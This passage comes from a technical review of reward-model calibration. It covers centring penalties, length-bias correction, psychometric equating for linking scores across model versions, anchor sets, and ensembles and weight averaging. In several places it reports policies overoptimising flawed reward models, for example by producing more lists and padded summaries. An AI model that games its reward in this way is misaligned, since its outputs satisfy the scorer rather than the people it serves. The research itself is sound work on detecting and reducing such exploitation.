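The transforms so far act on finished scores. Centring penalties act on the reward model while it learns, and so they can change which response it prefers. Fan and colleagues add the term

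$$c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y_c)^2+\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j=1}^{B-1} r(x,y_{r,j})^2\Big],$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty and each prompt comes with one chosen and $B-1$ rejected responses. Their training data are unusual. The prompt is the start of a passage from a mathematical web page, the chosen response is its real continuation, and the rejected responses are continuations of other passages.

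The penalty raised the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 from 6.4 to 7.7 points. Its effect on best-of-n was larger. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by the uncentred model peaked at a small $n$ and then fell below that of random choice, while the centred model's accuracy kept rising and then levelled off. The penalty must therefore have changed the order of some responses. Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed false high scores, which do more damage as the number of candidates grows.

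The batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation of Hong and colleagues penalises the squared average of a whole training batch instead. For $B$ pairs, it adds

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})+r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\Big)^2.$$

Raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected score by the same amount leaves this term unchanged, so it does not directly limit the gap between them. It mainly penalises the offset that all prompts share, and only weakly penalises differences between prompts. If the average score of a pair has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ across prompts, the expected penalty for a random batch of $B$ pairs is $\lambda(\mu^2+v/B)$. With 64 pairs in a batch, variation between prompts counts for one sixty-fourth as much as a shared offset of the same size.

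This penalty changes rankings too. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs at three levels of difficulty, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 left overall accuracy at about 70%, but accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.9% to 55.7% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.4% to 81.9%. In a separate test, a policy trained with a regularised reward model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model, and had a slightly higher win rate after adjustment for length. A team that changes the weight of a centring penalty has therefore made a new version of its reward model, and cannot assume that its scores are comparable with the old ones just because both versions average zero.

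### Removing a known bias

Some differences between versions come from a feature that the team can measure, such as length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on the feature:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of characters in the response. They estimate $b(\ell)$ from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it. Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 and responses of about 2,000 characters average 3.0. A short response with a score of 2.5 and a long one with 3.2 then have corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.2, so the short one now wins.

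The correction needs no new labels or training. Across 33 reward models, the better of two ways to estimate the local average raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character raised scores by 2.2 points on average.

The method assumes that long and short responses in the data used for the correction are equally good on average. If the longer responses are better, the method removes part of the quality signal. It also makes a response's score depend on the other responses in that data.

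The correction can remove one reason two versions rank responses differently. If the new version has a weaker length bias than the old one, correcting both on the same responses should bring their rankings closer together. The correction doesn't link their scores, though, because each version keeps its own scale and any other differences in what it rewards.

### How exam boards link two tests

Exam boards have the same problem whenever they write a new paper. If this year's paper is harder, a mark of 60 represents more skill than it did last year. Equating is the statistical adjustment that makes marks from the two papers comparable, and testing specialists have three standard methods. In the terms used for reward models, let the anchors have mean $\mu_1$, standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and distribution $F_1$ under the old version, and $\mu_2$, $\sigma_2$ and $F_2$ under the new one. An old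 score $s$ then becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean equating:}\quad & h(s)=s-\mu_1+\mu_2,\\
\text{linear equating:}\quad & h(s)=\mu_2+\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(s-\mu_1),\\
\text{equipercentile equating:}\quad & h(s)=F_2^{-1}\big(F_1(s)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Mean equating corrects a global offset, and linear equating also corrects the scale. Equipercentile equating matches each old score to the new score with the same share of anchors below it, so the mapping can be curved or straight.

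Suppose the anchors have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 under the old version, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 under the new one. The team's old cutoff was 2.0, half a standard deviation above the old mean. The matching point on the new scale is half a standard deviation above the new mean:

$$h(2.0)=-0.5+\frac{1.0}{2.0}\,(2.0-1.0)=0.0.$$

Mean equating would subtract 1.5 from the old cutoff of 2.0 and give 0.5, which corresponds to 3.0 on the old scale. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correct cutoff of 0.0 accepts 31% of responses, as before, while a cutoff of 0.5 accepts 16%. Equipercentile equating would also give 0.0, because a score half a standard deviation above the mean is at the 69th percentile of both distributions.

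#### Equating and prediction

A team might instead use ordinary linear regression to predict the new score from the old one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two versions on the anchors, the regression slope is $\rho\,\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, which is flatter than the linear equating slope unless the versions are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted new score for an old score of 2.0 is −0.1. Predicting back from −0.1 gives an old score of 1.64 instead of 2.0, so the two regressions aren't inverses of each other.

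Regression gives the best guess at one response's new score by pulling guesses towards the average, whereas equating preserves the spread of scores and therefore the share of responses above a cutoff. Confusing the two methods does the most harm when the scorers agree poorly. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges rated recorded conversations between strangers, and their scores correlated at no more than 0.32 with a measure of success based on the speakers' own survey answers.

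The researchers converted each judge's scores to the human scale and measured how far the resulting distribution was from the human one. Without conversion, the distance was 0.70. With 32 randomly chosen anchors, fitting a least-squares line increased it to 0.77, while matching the mean and standard deviation reduced it to 0.51. The least-squares line probably did worse because its slope is too flat. At a correlation of 0.3, it compresses the scores into less than a third of the human spread. Matching the lowest and highest scores gave the largest distance, 1.11, because it relies on the two most extreme anchors.

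#### Who takes which test

Different groups of students usually sit the two exam papers, and one group may be stronger. Exam boards therefore put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers. They use the marks on these questions to measure how the groups differ, then attribute the remaining difference in marks to the papers. They could instead give both papers to the same people, which removes the need for shared questions but is rarely practical.

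When linking reward model versions, each version is like a test and each response is like a person taking it. Scoring an anchor set of responses with both versions is therefore like having the same people take both tests. This is the stronger design, and it is quick because scoring a response takes seconds. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks. Every language model can answer every question, whereas human testing has to rely on smaller and less reliable sets of anchors. A team that has kept its old responses and their scores can use this design even if the old version no longer runs, since only the new version needs to score them.

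### When linked scores are interchangeable

A conversion function always exists on paper, because any two distributions have means and percentiles to match. In 2000, the testing researchers Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five conditions that separate true equating from weaker kinds of linking:

- The two tests measure the same thing.
- They measure it equally reliably.
- The conversion from the first test to the second is the exact reverse of the conversion from the second to the first.
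- A test-taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers.

Teams that update reward models tend to break the first two conditions on purpose. Retraining a model to stop rewarding padding changes what the score measures, and better labels should make the score more reliable. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proved that the fourth condition holds strictly only if both tests are free of error or are so alike that they need no equating. American universities accept a weaker standard when they use tables to compare SAT and ACT scores. Testing specialists call such a table a concordance, because the two exams cover different material and a student might do better on one than the other. Most links between reward model versions are concordances in this sense.

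The fifth condition is the easiest to test. Offsets that vary by prompt violate it, because each prompt then needs its own conversion. A team can check by fitting the link separately for different kinds of prompt, such as legal questions and creative writing. If the fitted lines differ by more than chance would explain, the team needs a separate link for each kind.

Even a link that is right on average cannot restore the old order of responses that the new version ranks differently, so Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring in that case. The correlation between the versions' scores on the anchors shows how much they will still disagree after linking. In the worked example, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the versions would disagree on 18% of responses even with exactly the right cutoff. The new version would reject 29% of the responses that the old one accepted and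 accept an equal number that the old one rejected, so the acceptance rate would stay the same.

### Linking in AI evaluation

AI evaluation research in 2026 uses all these ideas, but mostly to place new benchmark questions on an old scale or to match LLM judges to a trusted reference. Published tests of linking scores between successive versions of a trained reward model are hard to find.

#### Holding anchor questions fixed

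Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, add new datasets to a benchmark suite without retesting every older model. They use item response theory, which describes the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(a_i\cdot\theta+d_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of numbers for the model's abilities, $a_i$ measures how strongly the question depends on each ability, and $d_i$ reflects how easy the question is. The formula leaves the level of $\theta$ open, much as the Bradley-Terry model leaves the level of scores open. Adding a constant vector $k$ to every model's abilities and subtracting $a_i\cdot k$ from every $d_i$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. If researchers re-estimate everything whenever a dataset arrives, old and new ability estimates may therefore not be comparable.

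Fixed-parameter calibration, a standard technique in educational testing, prevents this. After fitting the first dataset, Habba and colleagues choose a set of anchor questions and freeze their $a_i$ and $d_i$. When they add the next dataset, they estimate these values only for its questions, so the frozen anchors keep the scale fixed. A new language model answers only the anchor questions, and the formula predicts its accuracy on the full suite.

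In tests with about 400 models on each of two benchmark suites, predictions from 100 anchors per dataset were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. On the larger suite, which combines six datasets, the rank correlation between the predicted and true orders of models was 0.94, compared with 0.91 from averaging accuracy over 100 random questions. With 25 questions, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82, so the statistical model helps more when there are fewer anchors.

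These numbers don't apply directly to reward models. They come from questions marked against an answer key, so the scorer never changed. The method also needs many models to estimate each question's properties. On the six-dataset suite, it became reliable only with about 100 reference models, but a team that retrains a reward model typically has just two versions to compare.

#### Straight lines and flexible curves

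*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line with a flexible curve for correcting a biased judge. The target was GPT-4's average rating of 1,700 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the judge by lowering GPT-4's scores, compressing their range, adding a bend and some noise, and raising the scores of some answers marked as verbose. The line comes from a regression that also estimates its uncertainty, and the curve comes from a small neural network that moves each score gradually along the scale.

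The table gives results on 200 answers that were not used to fit either method. The last column shows how much the distribution of corrected scores differs from that of GPT-4's ratings, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Average error per answer | Difference between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
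| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| Curve | 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.058 |
| Curve | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.026 |

A hundred anchors were enough to correct the average. More anchors didn't improve the straight-line fit, because a straight line can't match a curved relationship. The curved fit kept improving, but 1,400 extra labels reduced its error per answer by only 0.02 points.

Morandi concludes that the line matches the distribution better with 100 anchors, but the evidence is weak. When he repeated the experiment for the line with 50 random seeds, the difference between distributions averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The 0.031 in the table was low by chance, and the curve's 0.058, from a single run, is no worse than the line's average. The artificial judge's scores also bend in a way that a line cannot fit, which favours the curve.

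The slope is the most useful part of the line for monitoring. Morandi suggests an alert when the chance that the slope is below 0.3 exceeds 5%, because at such a low slope the judge's scores barely follow the reference and no correction will fix them. A team could use a similar check when linking two versions of a reward model, but with the correlation instead of the slope, because the slope also depends on the scales of the two versions.

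#### Matching percentiles

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) apply equipercentile equating to LLM judges. Their version updates the two distributions after every labelled example, so it can start with few labels and improve as more arrive. They compared it with 16 other methods on five datasets with human ratings on five-point scales. The four judges they used ranged from GPT-5 to open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters.

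Percentile matching ranked first overall. It cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and brought the distribution of scores closer to the human one than any other kind of method did. The rank correlation between judges and people was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Increasing maps cannot change rank correlation, and the other methods did not change it in practice. Calibration therefore made the judges' scores more like human scores without making the judges better at telling good responses from bad.

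A map built from two score distributions ignores which scores belong to the same item. Morandi objects that it might therefore turn a high score into a low one, but an equipercentile map cannot do that because higher scores always map to higher scores. The more serious problem is that it matches the distributions of two unrelated scorers just as well as those of two similar ones, so a good match is no evidence that the scorers agree.

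Züfle and colleagues put conversation judges' scores on a shared scale, but most of the judges' scores were still a poor guide to which calls succeeded. The researchers fitted each judge's conversion on the recordings of strangers and applied it to 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Yet most of the judges were no better at picking the more successful of two calls than a rule that always picks the shorter one. That rule was right 65% of the time, while human raters were right 84% of the time.

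### How many anchors a link needs

The number of anchors depends on how well the two versions agree and how far the cutoff is from the average. If the anchors are a random sample of the responses that matter and the scores are roughly normal, the standard error of a linearly equated cutoff is about

$$\sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\big[2+(1+\rho)z^2\big]}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of anchors and $z$ is the cutoff's distance from the old mean in standard deviations. The first term in the square brackets comes from uncertainty about the means, and the second from uncertainty about the scale. The table gives the number of anchors needed for a standard error of 0.1 new standard deviations. Its last column gives the share of responses on which the versions disagree even if the cutoff is exactly right.

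| Correlation between versions | Anchors for a cutoff 0.5 SD above the mean | Anchors for a cutoff 2 SD above the mean | Remaining disagreement at 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 49 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 49 | 184 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 119 | 400 | 29% |

More anchors make the cutoff more accurate but don't reduce the disagreement in the last column. A safety monitor, whose threshold is far out in the tail, needs several times as many anchors as a filter that keeps the top third for the same accuracy. It may also need greater precision, because an error of 0.1 standard deviations in the threshold would change the earlier monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.75% or 1.3%.

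The formula also assumes that anchors are independent, which fails if many of them answer the same prompt. Suppose retraining gives each prompt its own offset, with a standard deviation of one point. If 200 anchors are spread over 200 prompts, these offsets add a standard error of 0.07 points to the estimated average shift. If the 200 anchors answer only ten prompts, the standard error is 0.32. A team with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many prompts with few responses each, though it cannot learn the offset of a prompt outside the set, however many anchors it uses.

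Experiments with LLM judges suggest similar numbers. Züfle and colleagues recommend 32 anchors with mean and standard deviation matching, and have published a fixed set for new judges. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 labelled examples left the error about 9% above the lowest in the same run, and stopping after 200 left it 5% to 6% above. Rules for detecting when the map had settled did worse than stopping at either fixed number. On one dataset, where every prompt has its own marking criteria, no method calibrated the judges well, even with all the labels. Subasic and colleagues advise fitting a separate map for each task or criterion.

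#### Which responses to choose

Careful selection of anchors matters most for small sets. With eight anchors, Züfle and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets and chose the one that performed best on other models' scores, which reduced the distance to the human distribution from 0.64 to 0.49. With 128 anchors, chosen and random sets performed about equally well.

Anchors also need to cover the whole range. Habba and colleagues grouped similar questions and took one from each group. This predicted accuracy much better than taking the questions that separated strong from weak models most sharply, because those questions were too much alike. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses new language models that are much stronger or weaker than those used to build the anchor set. Few anchors are near such a model's level, so the estimate of its ability is poor. The method generates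 new questions near that level and attaches them to the existing scale. A team whose policy has improved would similarly need to add strong responses to its anchors before linking a cutoff at the top of the range.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, study a different kind of anchor, a fixed opponent that some benchmarks compare each language model with instead of comparing every pair. They tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with the one from all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.96 with the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the anchor to 0.82 with o3, the strongest model in the set. Against a ranking based on human votes, the best anchor gave 0.58 and o3 gave 0.32.

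When models are scored against a very strong opponent, many of the comparisons don't help rank them. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to rank the others. On average, two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts when the opponent was o3, compared with 61% when it was the most informative opponent. Detecting that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models' verdicts differ takes 617 such prompts. This requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the opponent and about 1,012 with the most informative one, both more than the benchmark contains.

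If a team charts its policy's win rate against a frozen old policy, the chart can flatten near 100% as new policies improve and beat the old one almost every time. The team can switch to a stronger opponent, but it should first measure several policies' win rates against both opponents so that it can link the two parts of the chart.

### Anchors that leak into training

An anchor set works only if the new version scores the anchor responses the same way as any others, which is no longer true if the anchors end up in its training data. Preference training keeps widening the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data, so if anchors leak into it, their scores may be more spread out than those of fresh responses of the same quality.

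In the worked example, suppose fresh responses have a standard deviation of 1.0 under the new version, but leaked anchors have a standard deviation of 1.5. Linear equating then puts the new cutoff at $-0.5+0.75\times 1.0=0.25$ instead of 0.0. The new cutoff accepts 23% of fresh responses, where the old one accepted 31%, and the mistake cannot be detected from the anchor scores.

Hong and colleagues found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model represents familiar and unfamiliar text differently, though they did not test leaked anchors. The model's internal states effectively used 23 independent directions on the training data and 34 on a separate benchmark. When they added their regularisation, the figure was about 33 on both. In another experiment, the reward model's agreement with a reference scorer on new prompts fell from a τ of 0.71 to 0.59 when the responses came from language models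 absent from the training data.

Anchors can leak into training data by accident, because they often come from the same logs as preference data and a published anchor set may end up in later training collections. A team can reduce the risk by removing anchor prompts and near copies of them from all training data, including the prompts used to train the policy.

A team could deliberately train on the anchors by adding a penalty such as $\big(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}\big)^2$ for each one. This would pull the new version towards the old scale, similar to fixed-parameter calibration. It could help, since the preference loss doesn't penalise a change in the overall level of scores. But close agreement on those anchors would then show only that the penalty had worked. To find out whether the scale carried over to other responses, the team would need a second anchor set kept out of training.

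## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models, called members, with a rule that combines their scores into one. Developers hope that averaging will cancel the quirks that a model picks up from its random seed or the order of its training data, and that disagreement between members will indicate that a score is unreliable.

The first hope bears directly on retraining. If part of the change between two versions comes from the luck of a single training run, an average over several runs should change less. How much less depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ members has error variance

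$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below half.

### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for $k$ members:

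$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The worst-case rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, to keep a policy from exploiting one faulty member. The variance-penalised rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement between members, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Both rules require the members' scores to be on a common scale, which preference training does not guarantee.

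#### Members with different offsets

Suppose three members differ only in the level of their scores, so that member $i$ gives each response to a prompt the score $s+c_i$, where $s$ depends on the response and the offset $c_i$ does not. The minimum then always comes from the member with the lowest offset, and the other two have no effect on it. The variance between members equals the variance of the offsets, even though the members agree about which response is better and by how much. If the offsets differ between prompts, a team that sends high-disagreement responses to a person will pick responses to prompts with widely spaced offsets, rather than responses whose quality is uncertain.

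The ensemble is meant to outvote a member that makes a mistake, but it can also fail to do this. In the table, members A, B and C score a good answer and a flawed one, and C overrates the flawed one. The last two columns add offsets of 3, 0 and −6 to the same scores. The penalised rule uses $\lambda=0.5$.

| | Good answer | Flawed answer | Good answer, with offsets | Flawed answer, with offsets |
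|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Member B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Member C | 2 | 5 | −4 | −1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Variance-penalised | 2.0 | −1.1 | −6.0 | −0.8 |

Without offsets, all three rules choose the good answer. With offsets, only the mean still does, because the offsets change its value by the same amount for both answers. The minimum now ranks the answers as C does, and C is the only member that ranks them wrongly. The penalised rule also chooses the flawed answer, because the offsets raise the variance of the good answer's scores from zero to 14. The flawed answer's variance is only 2.9, because C's mistake happens to bring its score closer to the others.

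#### Members with different scales

Shifting all of one member's scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers. Unequal scales can change the ranking, because a raw mean gives more weight to members whose scores are more widely spread. Suppose A and B each score answer 1 one point above answer 2. C's scores spread five times as widely, and C scores answer 2 three points above answer 1, a small gap on its scale. The average gap is $(1+1-3)/3=-0.33$, so answer 2 wins. If the team divides each member's scores by their standard deviation (1, 1 and 5), the average gap becomes $(1+1-0.6)/3=0.47$ and answer 1 wins.

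Even when all members share a scale, a variance penalty can also change how responses rank if that scale changes between releases. Halving every score halves the mean but divides the variance by four. Suppose one response has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and another has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Subtracting $\lambda=0.5$ times the variance gives them 2.0 and 2.25, so the second ranks higher. After halving, they get 1.25 and 1.19, so the first ranks higher. A value of $\lambda$ that suited one release can therefore be wrong for the next. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this, because the standard deviation shrinks at the same rate as the mean.

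#### What standardising repairs

Converting each reward model's scores to z-scores on a shared reference set removes global offsets and differences in scale. If offsets vary by prompt, the scores also need to be centred within each prompt. The Poolwise study showed that centring by prompt works better for best-of-n than for data filtering.

The reference responses should not be the candidates being scored. If the team centres each member in the table on the two answers it is scoring, C's scores become −1.5 for the good answer and 1.5 for the flawed one, while A's and B's become 1 and −1. The minimum is then −1.5 for the good answer and −1 for the flawed one, so the flawed answer again scores higher. With many candidates per prompt, one overrated answer distorts the average less.

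Rescaling every ensemble member's scores to the same spread isn't always right. One member's scores may be more spread out because it trained longer, and shrinking them is then sensible. But if the cause is more consistent training labels, the large gaps between its scores carry information. Comparing each member's score gaps with how often people agree on held-out comparisons would distinguish the two cases.

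Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with offsets during training instead. They point out that if members choose different constants for a prompt, the median and the minimum are meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2\Big],\qquad \eta=0.01.$$

This pulls the midpoint of the two scores in each training pair towards zero without constraining the gap between them. Ensemble members trained on the same pairs then share a zero point, at least on prompts like those in training. Members from different releases may not, because the zero point depends on the training responses, as it does with Fan and colleagues' penalty.

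### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of people to label the training comparisons and later judge the results. Each ensemble had five small reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. In half the experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

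In best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually made the answers worse as $n$ grew, but the two cautious rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented this decline when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

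The experiments also support the idea that disagreement between members can be a sign of overrated responses. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean score, which suggests that the policy was finding responses that only some members overrated. When the policy trained on the penalised score instead, the variance grew by about 20%.

Coste and colleagues describe no step that puts the ensemble members' scores on a common scale. Sharing a starting model and data may have kept the members' offsets small, but the ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen language model show that this isn't guaranteed. The cautious rules might have worked even better on standardised scores.

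#### Twenty-five models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models per task from each, for a total of 25 per task and size. Accuracy on held-out comparisons varied little among them. For the largest models, it averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

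Two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose the same best-of-16 response 39% to 45% of the time, depending on task and size. Models from the same pretraining seed agreed 55% to 70% of the time. A team that retrained a reward model and changed only the fine-tuning seed would see the same accuracy but get a different best-of-16 response on 30% to 45% of prompts.

Because of this variety, ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. On summaries, the response that a single large reward model picked from 64 beat a response from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the mean of five models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90.0% with the mean of five that didn't. A bigger reward model trained on the same data judged the responses, so all three percentages may be too high, but a separately trained LLM judge also favoured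 ensembles. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum reached 88.3%.

#### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles did not stop policies from exploiting mistakes that all members made. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the training data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers.

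Disagreement gave no warning in these cases because the members agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why adding members doesn't fix a shared error. If the $n$ members are independent draws from the same training process and their scores are bounded, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If that average model scores lists too highly, adding members only brings the policy closer to one trained with the same bias.

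The difference in labels probably explains why Coste and colleagues' results were more hopeful. Randomly flipped labels don't bias a reward model in any particular direction, whereas real annotators who prefer long answers bias every member of the ensemble the same way. When reward models are retrained, an ensemble can therefore average out random variation between training runs, but not the effects of a change in the annotators, the instructions or the training data.

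### Ensembles of successive versions

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help when a team keeps retraining its reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using four rounds of training on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model labelled the pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers then trained a new small reward model from the same base with a fresh random head. They trained a policy against one of four rewards: the latest model's score, the mean score of all the small models so far, the minimum of those scores, or the score of a single model made by averaging those models' weights.

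All four methods beat the result of the first round, in which the policy's quality collapsed once it had moved far from its starting point. But the mean gave no significant gain over using only the latest model. The best method was to keep one reward model and retrain it on the comparisons from every round so far. By round four, the four-member ensemble as a whole had learned from the same comparisons as that model, so the advantage came from training one model on all the data. When the researchers increased the reward models' size from 70 to 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved a lot and came close to the model trained on all the data. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round.

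#### Standardising before a comparison

Wolf and colleagues measured how close each reward model had come to the one standing in for people. They rescaled both models' scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. Unlike a comparison of averages, it also responds to differences among the highest scores, where a policy ends up during training.

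Like the EPIC distance, this measure cannot show whether an old threshold still works. It also compares score distributions, not the scores of individual responses, so two models that rank the responses in opposite orders can have a discrepancy of zero if their scores are distributed alike.

Wolf and colleagues standardised scores only for this comparison. Their formulas for the mean and the minimum use raw scores, even though the ensemble members had different random heads and were trained on responses from different policies. Mismatched scales could therefore explain some of the ensembles' weak performance. Repeating the experiment with standardised scores would be an easy way to settle this.

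### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five models costs five times as much to run. Weight averaging avoids this by merging the members into a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train $M$ reward models with different data orders and settings, then average each parameter:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

Averaging the members' weights works only if the members are compatible. Suppose a reward model has two internal units, one measuring correctness $c$ and the other length $\ell$, and its score is $2c-\ell$. A second model computes the same score with the two units in swapped positions. After averaging, each unit measures $(c+\ell)/2$ and has an output weight of $(2-1)/2=0.5$. The merged model's score is $0.5c+0.5\ell$, so it rewards length, which both original models penalised.

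Members that start from the same pretrained model tend to keep their hidden units in the same roles during fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues also train the head alone before fine-tuning the rest, because a random head can disrupt the pretrained features. For models without a common start, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that match hidden units before averaging. A team that moves to a new base model therefore cannot simply average its new reward model with the old one. The members that differ most usefully, according to Eisenstein and colleagues' finding, are also the hardest to merge.

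In Ramé and colleagues' summarisation tests, a large language model preferred a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model over one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging weights also made reward models memorise fewer wrong labels. Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging the models' scores makes the feature's contribution proportional to $p$, while averaging the weights of many models makes it proportional to $p^2$. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 0.81 and one that 20% learn counts 0.04, so features learned by chance have almost no effect.

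Later work supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges models that steer a language model's choice of words. It gets nearly the same results as an ensemble that averages their predictions, though the ensemble was slightly better in one case. *UMM-RM* (2025) splits one reward model into several expert parts and merges them again after training, with a fixed weight for the part they share. According to the paper, merging may reduce variance but increase bias.

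#### Scale between releases

Averaging the weights of several reward models should keep the level of scores somewhat steadier from one release to the next. When the models are similar, averaging their weights works much like averaging their scores, which reduces the random part of each release's offset. However, the published evidence for WARM covers accuracy and policy quality, and both can stay the same while every score shifts.

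In Ramé and colleagues' simplified model, the scale of the scores also depends on how many models are merged. With $M$ models, the expected weight of a feature is $p^2+p(1-p)/M$. If $p=0.8$, this is 0.80 for a single model, 0.72 for two and 0.67 for six. A team that went from one model to an average of six would see score gaps shrink by about a sixth, with no change in the data. Real networks are more complicated, but a team should treat a change in the number of merged models as a new version and link the scores again.

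### Replacing one member at a time

A team with a five-model ensemble could retrain one model per month instead of all five at once. If every new model shares a change, such as stricter labels, this only spreads the change over five months. For example, if the ensemble averages its models' scores and each new model scores every response 0.5 points lower than the one it replaces, the average falls by 0.1 points per month until it is 0.5 points lower.

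| Members replaced | Shift in mean | Shift in median | Shift in minimum | Standard deviation between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If an ensemble's members are replaced one at a time with retrained models that give lower scores, the mean score falls gradually, but the minimum drops by the full amount at the first replacement. If the new models gave higher scores, the minimum would not change until the last replacement. The spread between members rises and then falls during the changeover, so an alarm based on disagreement could go off partway through even though no response had become harder to judge.

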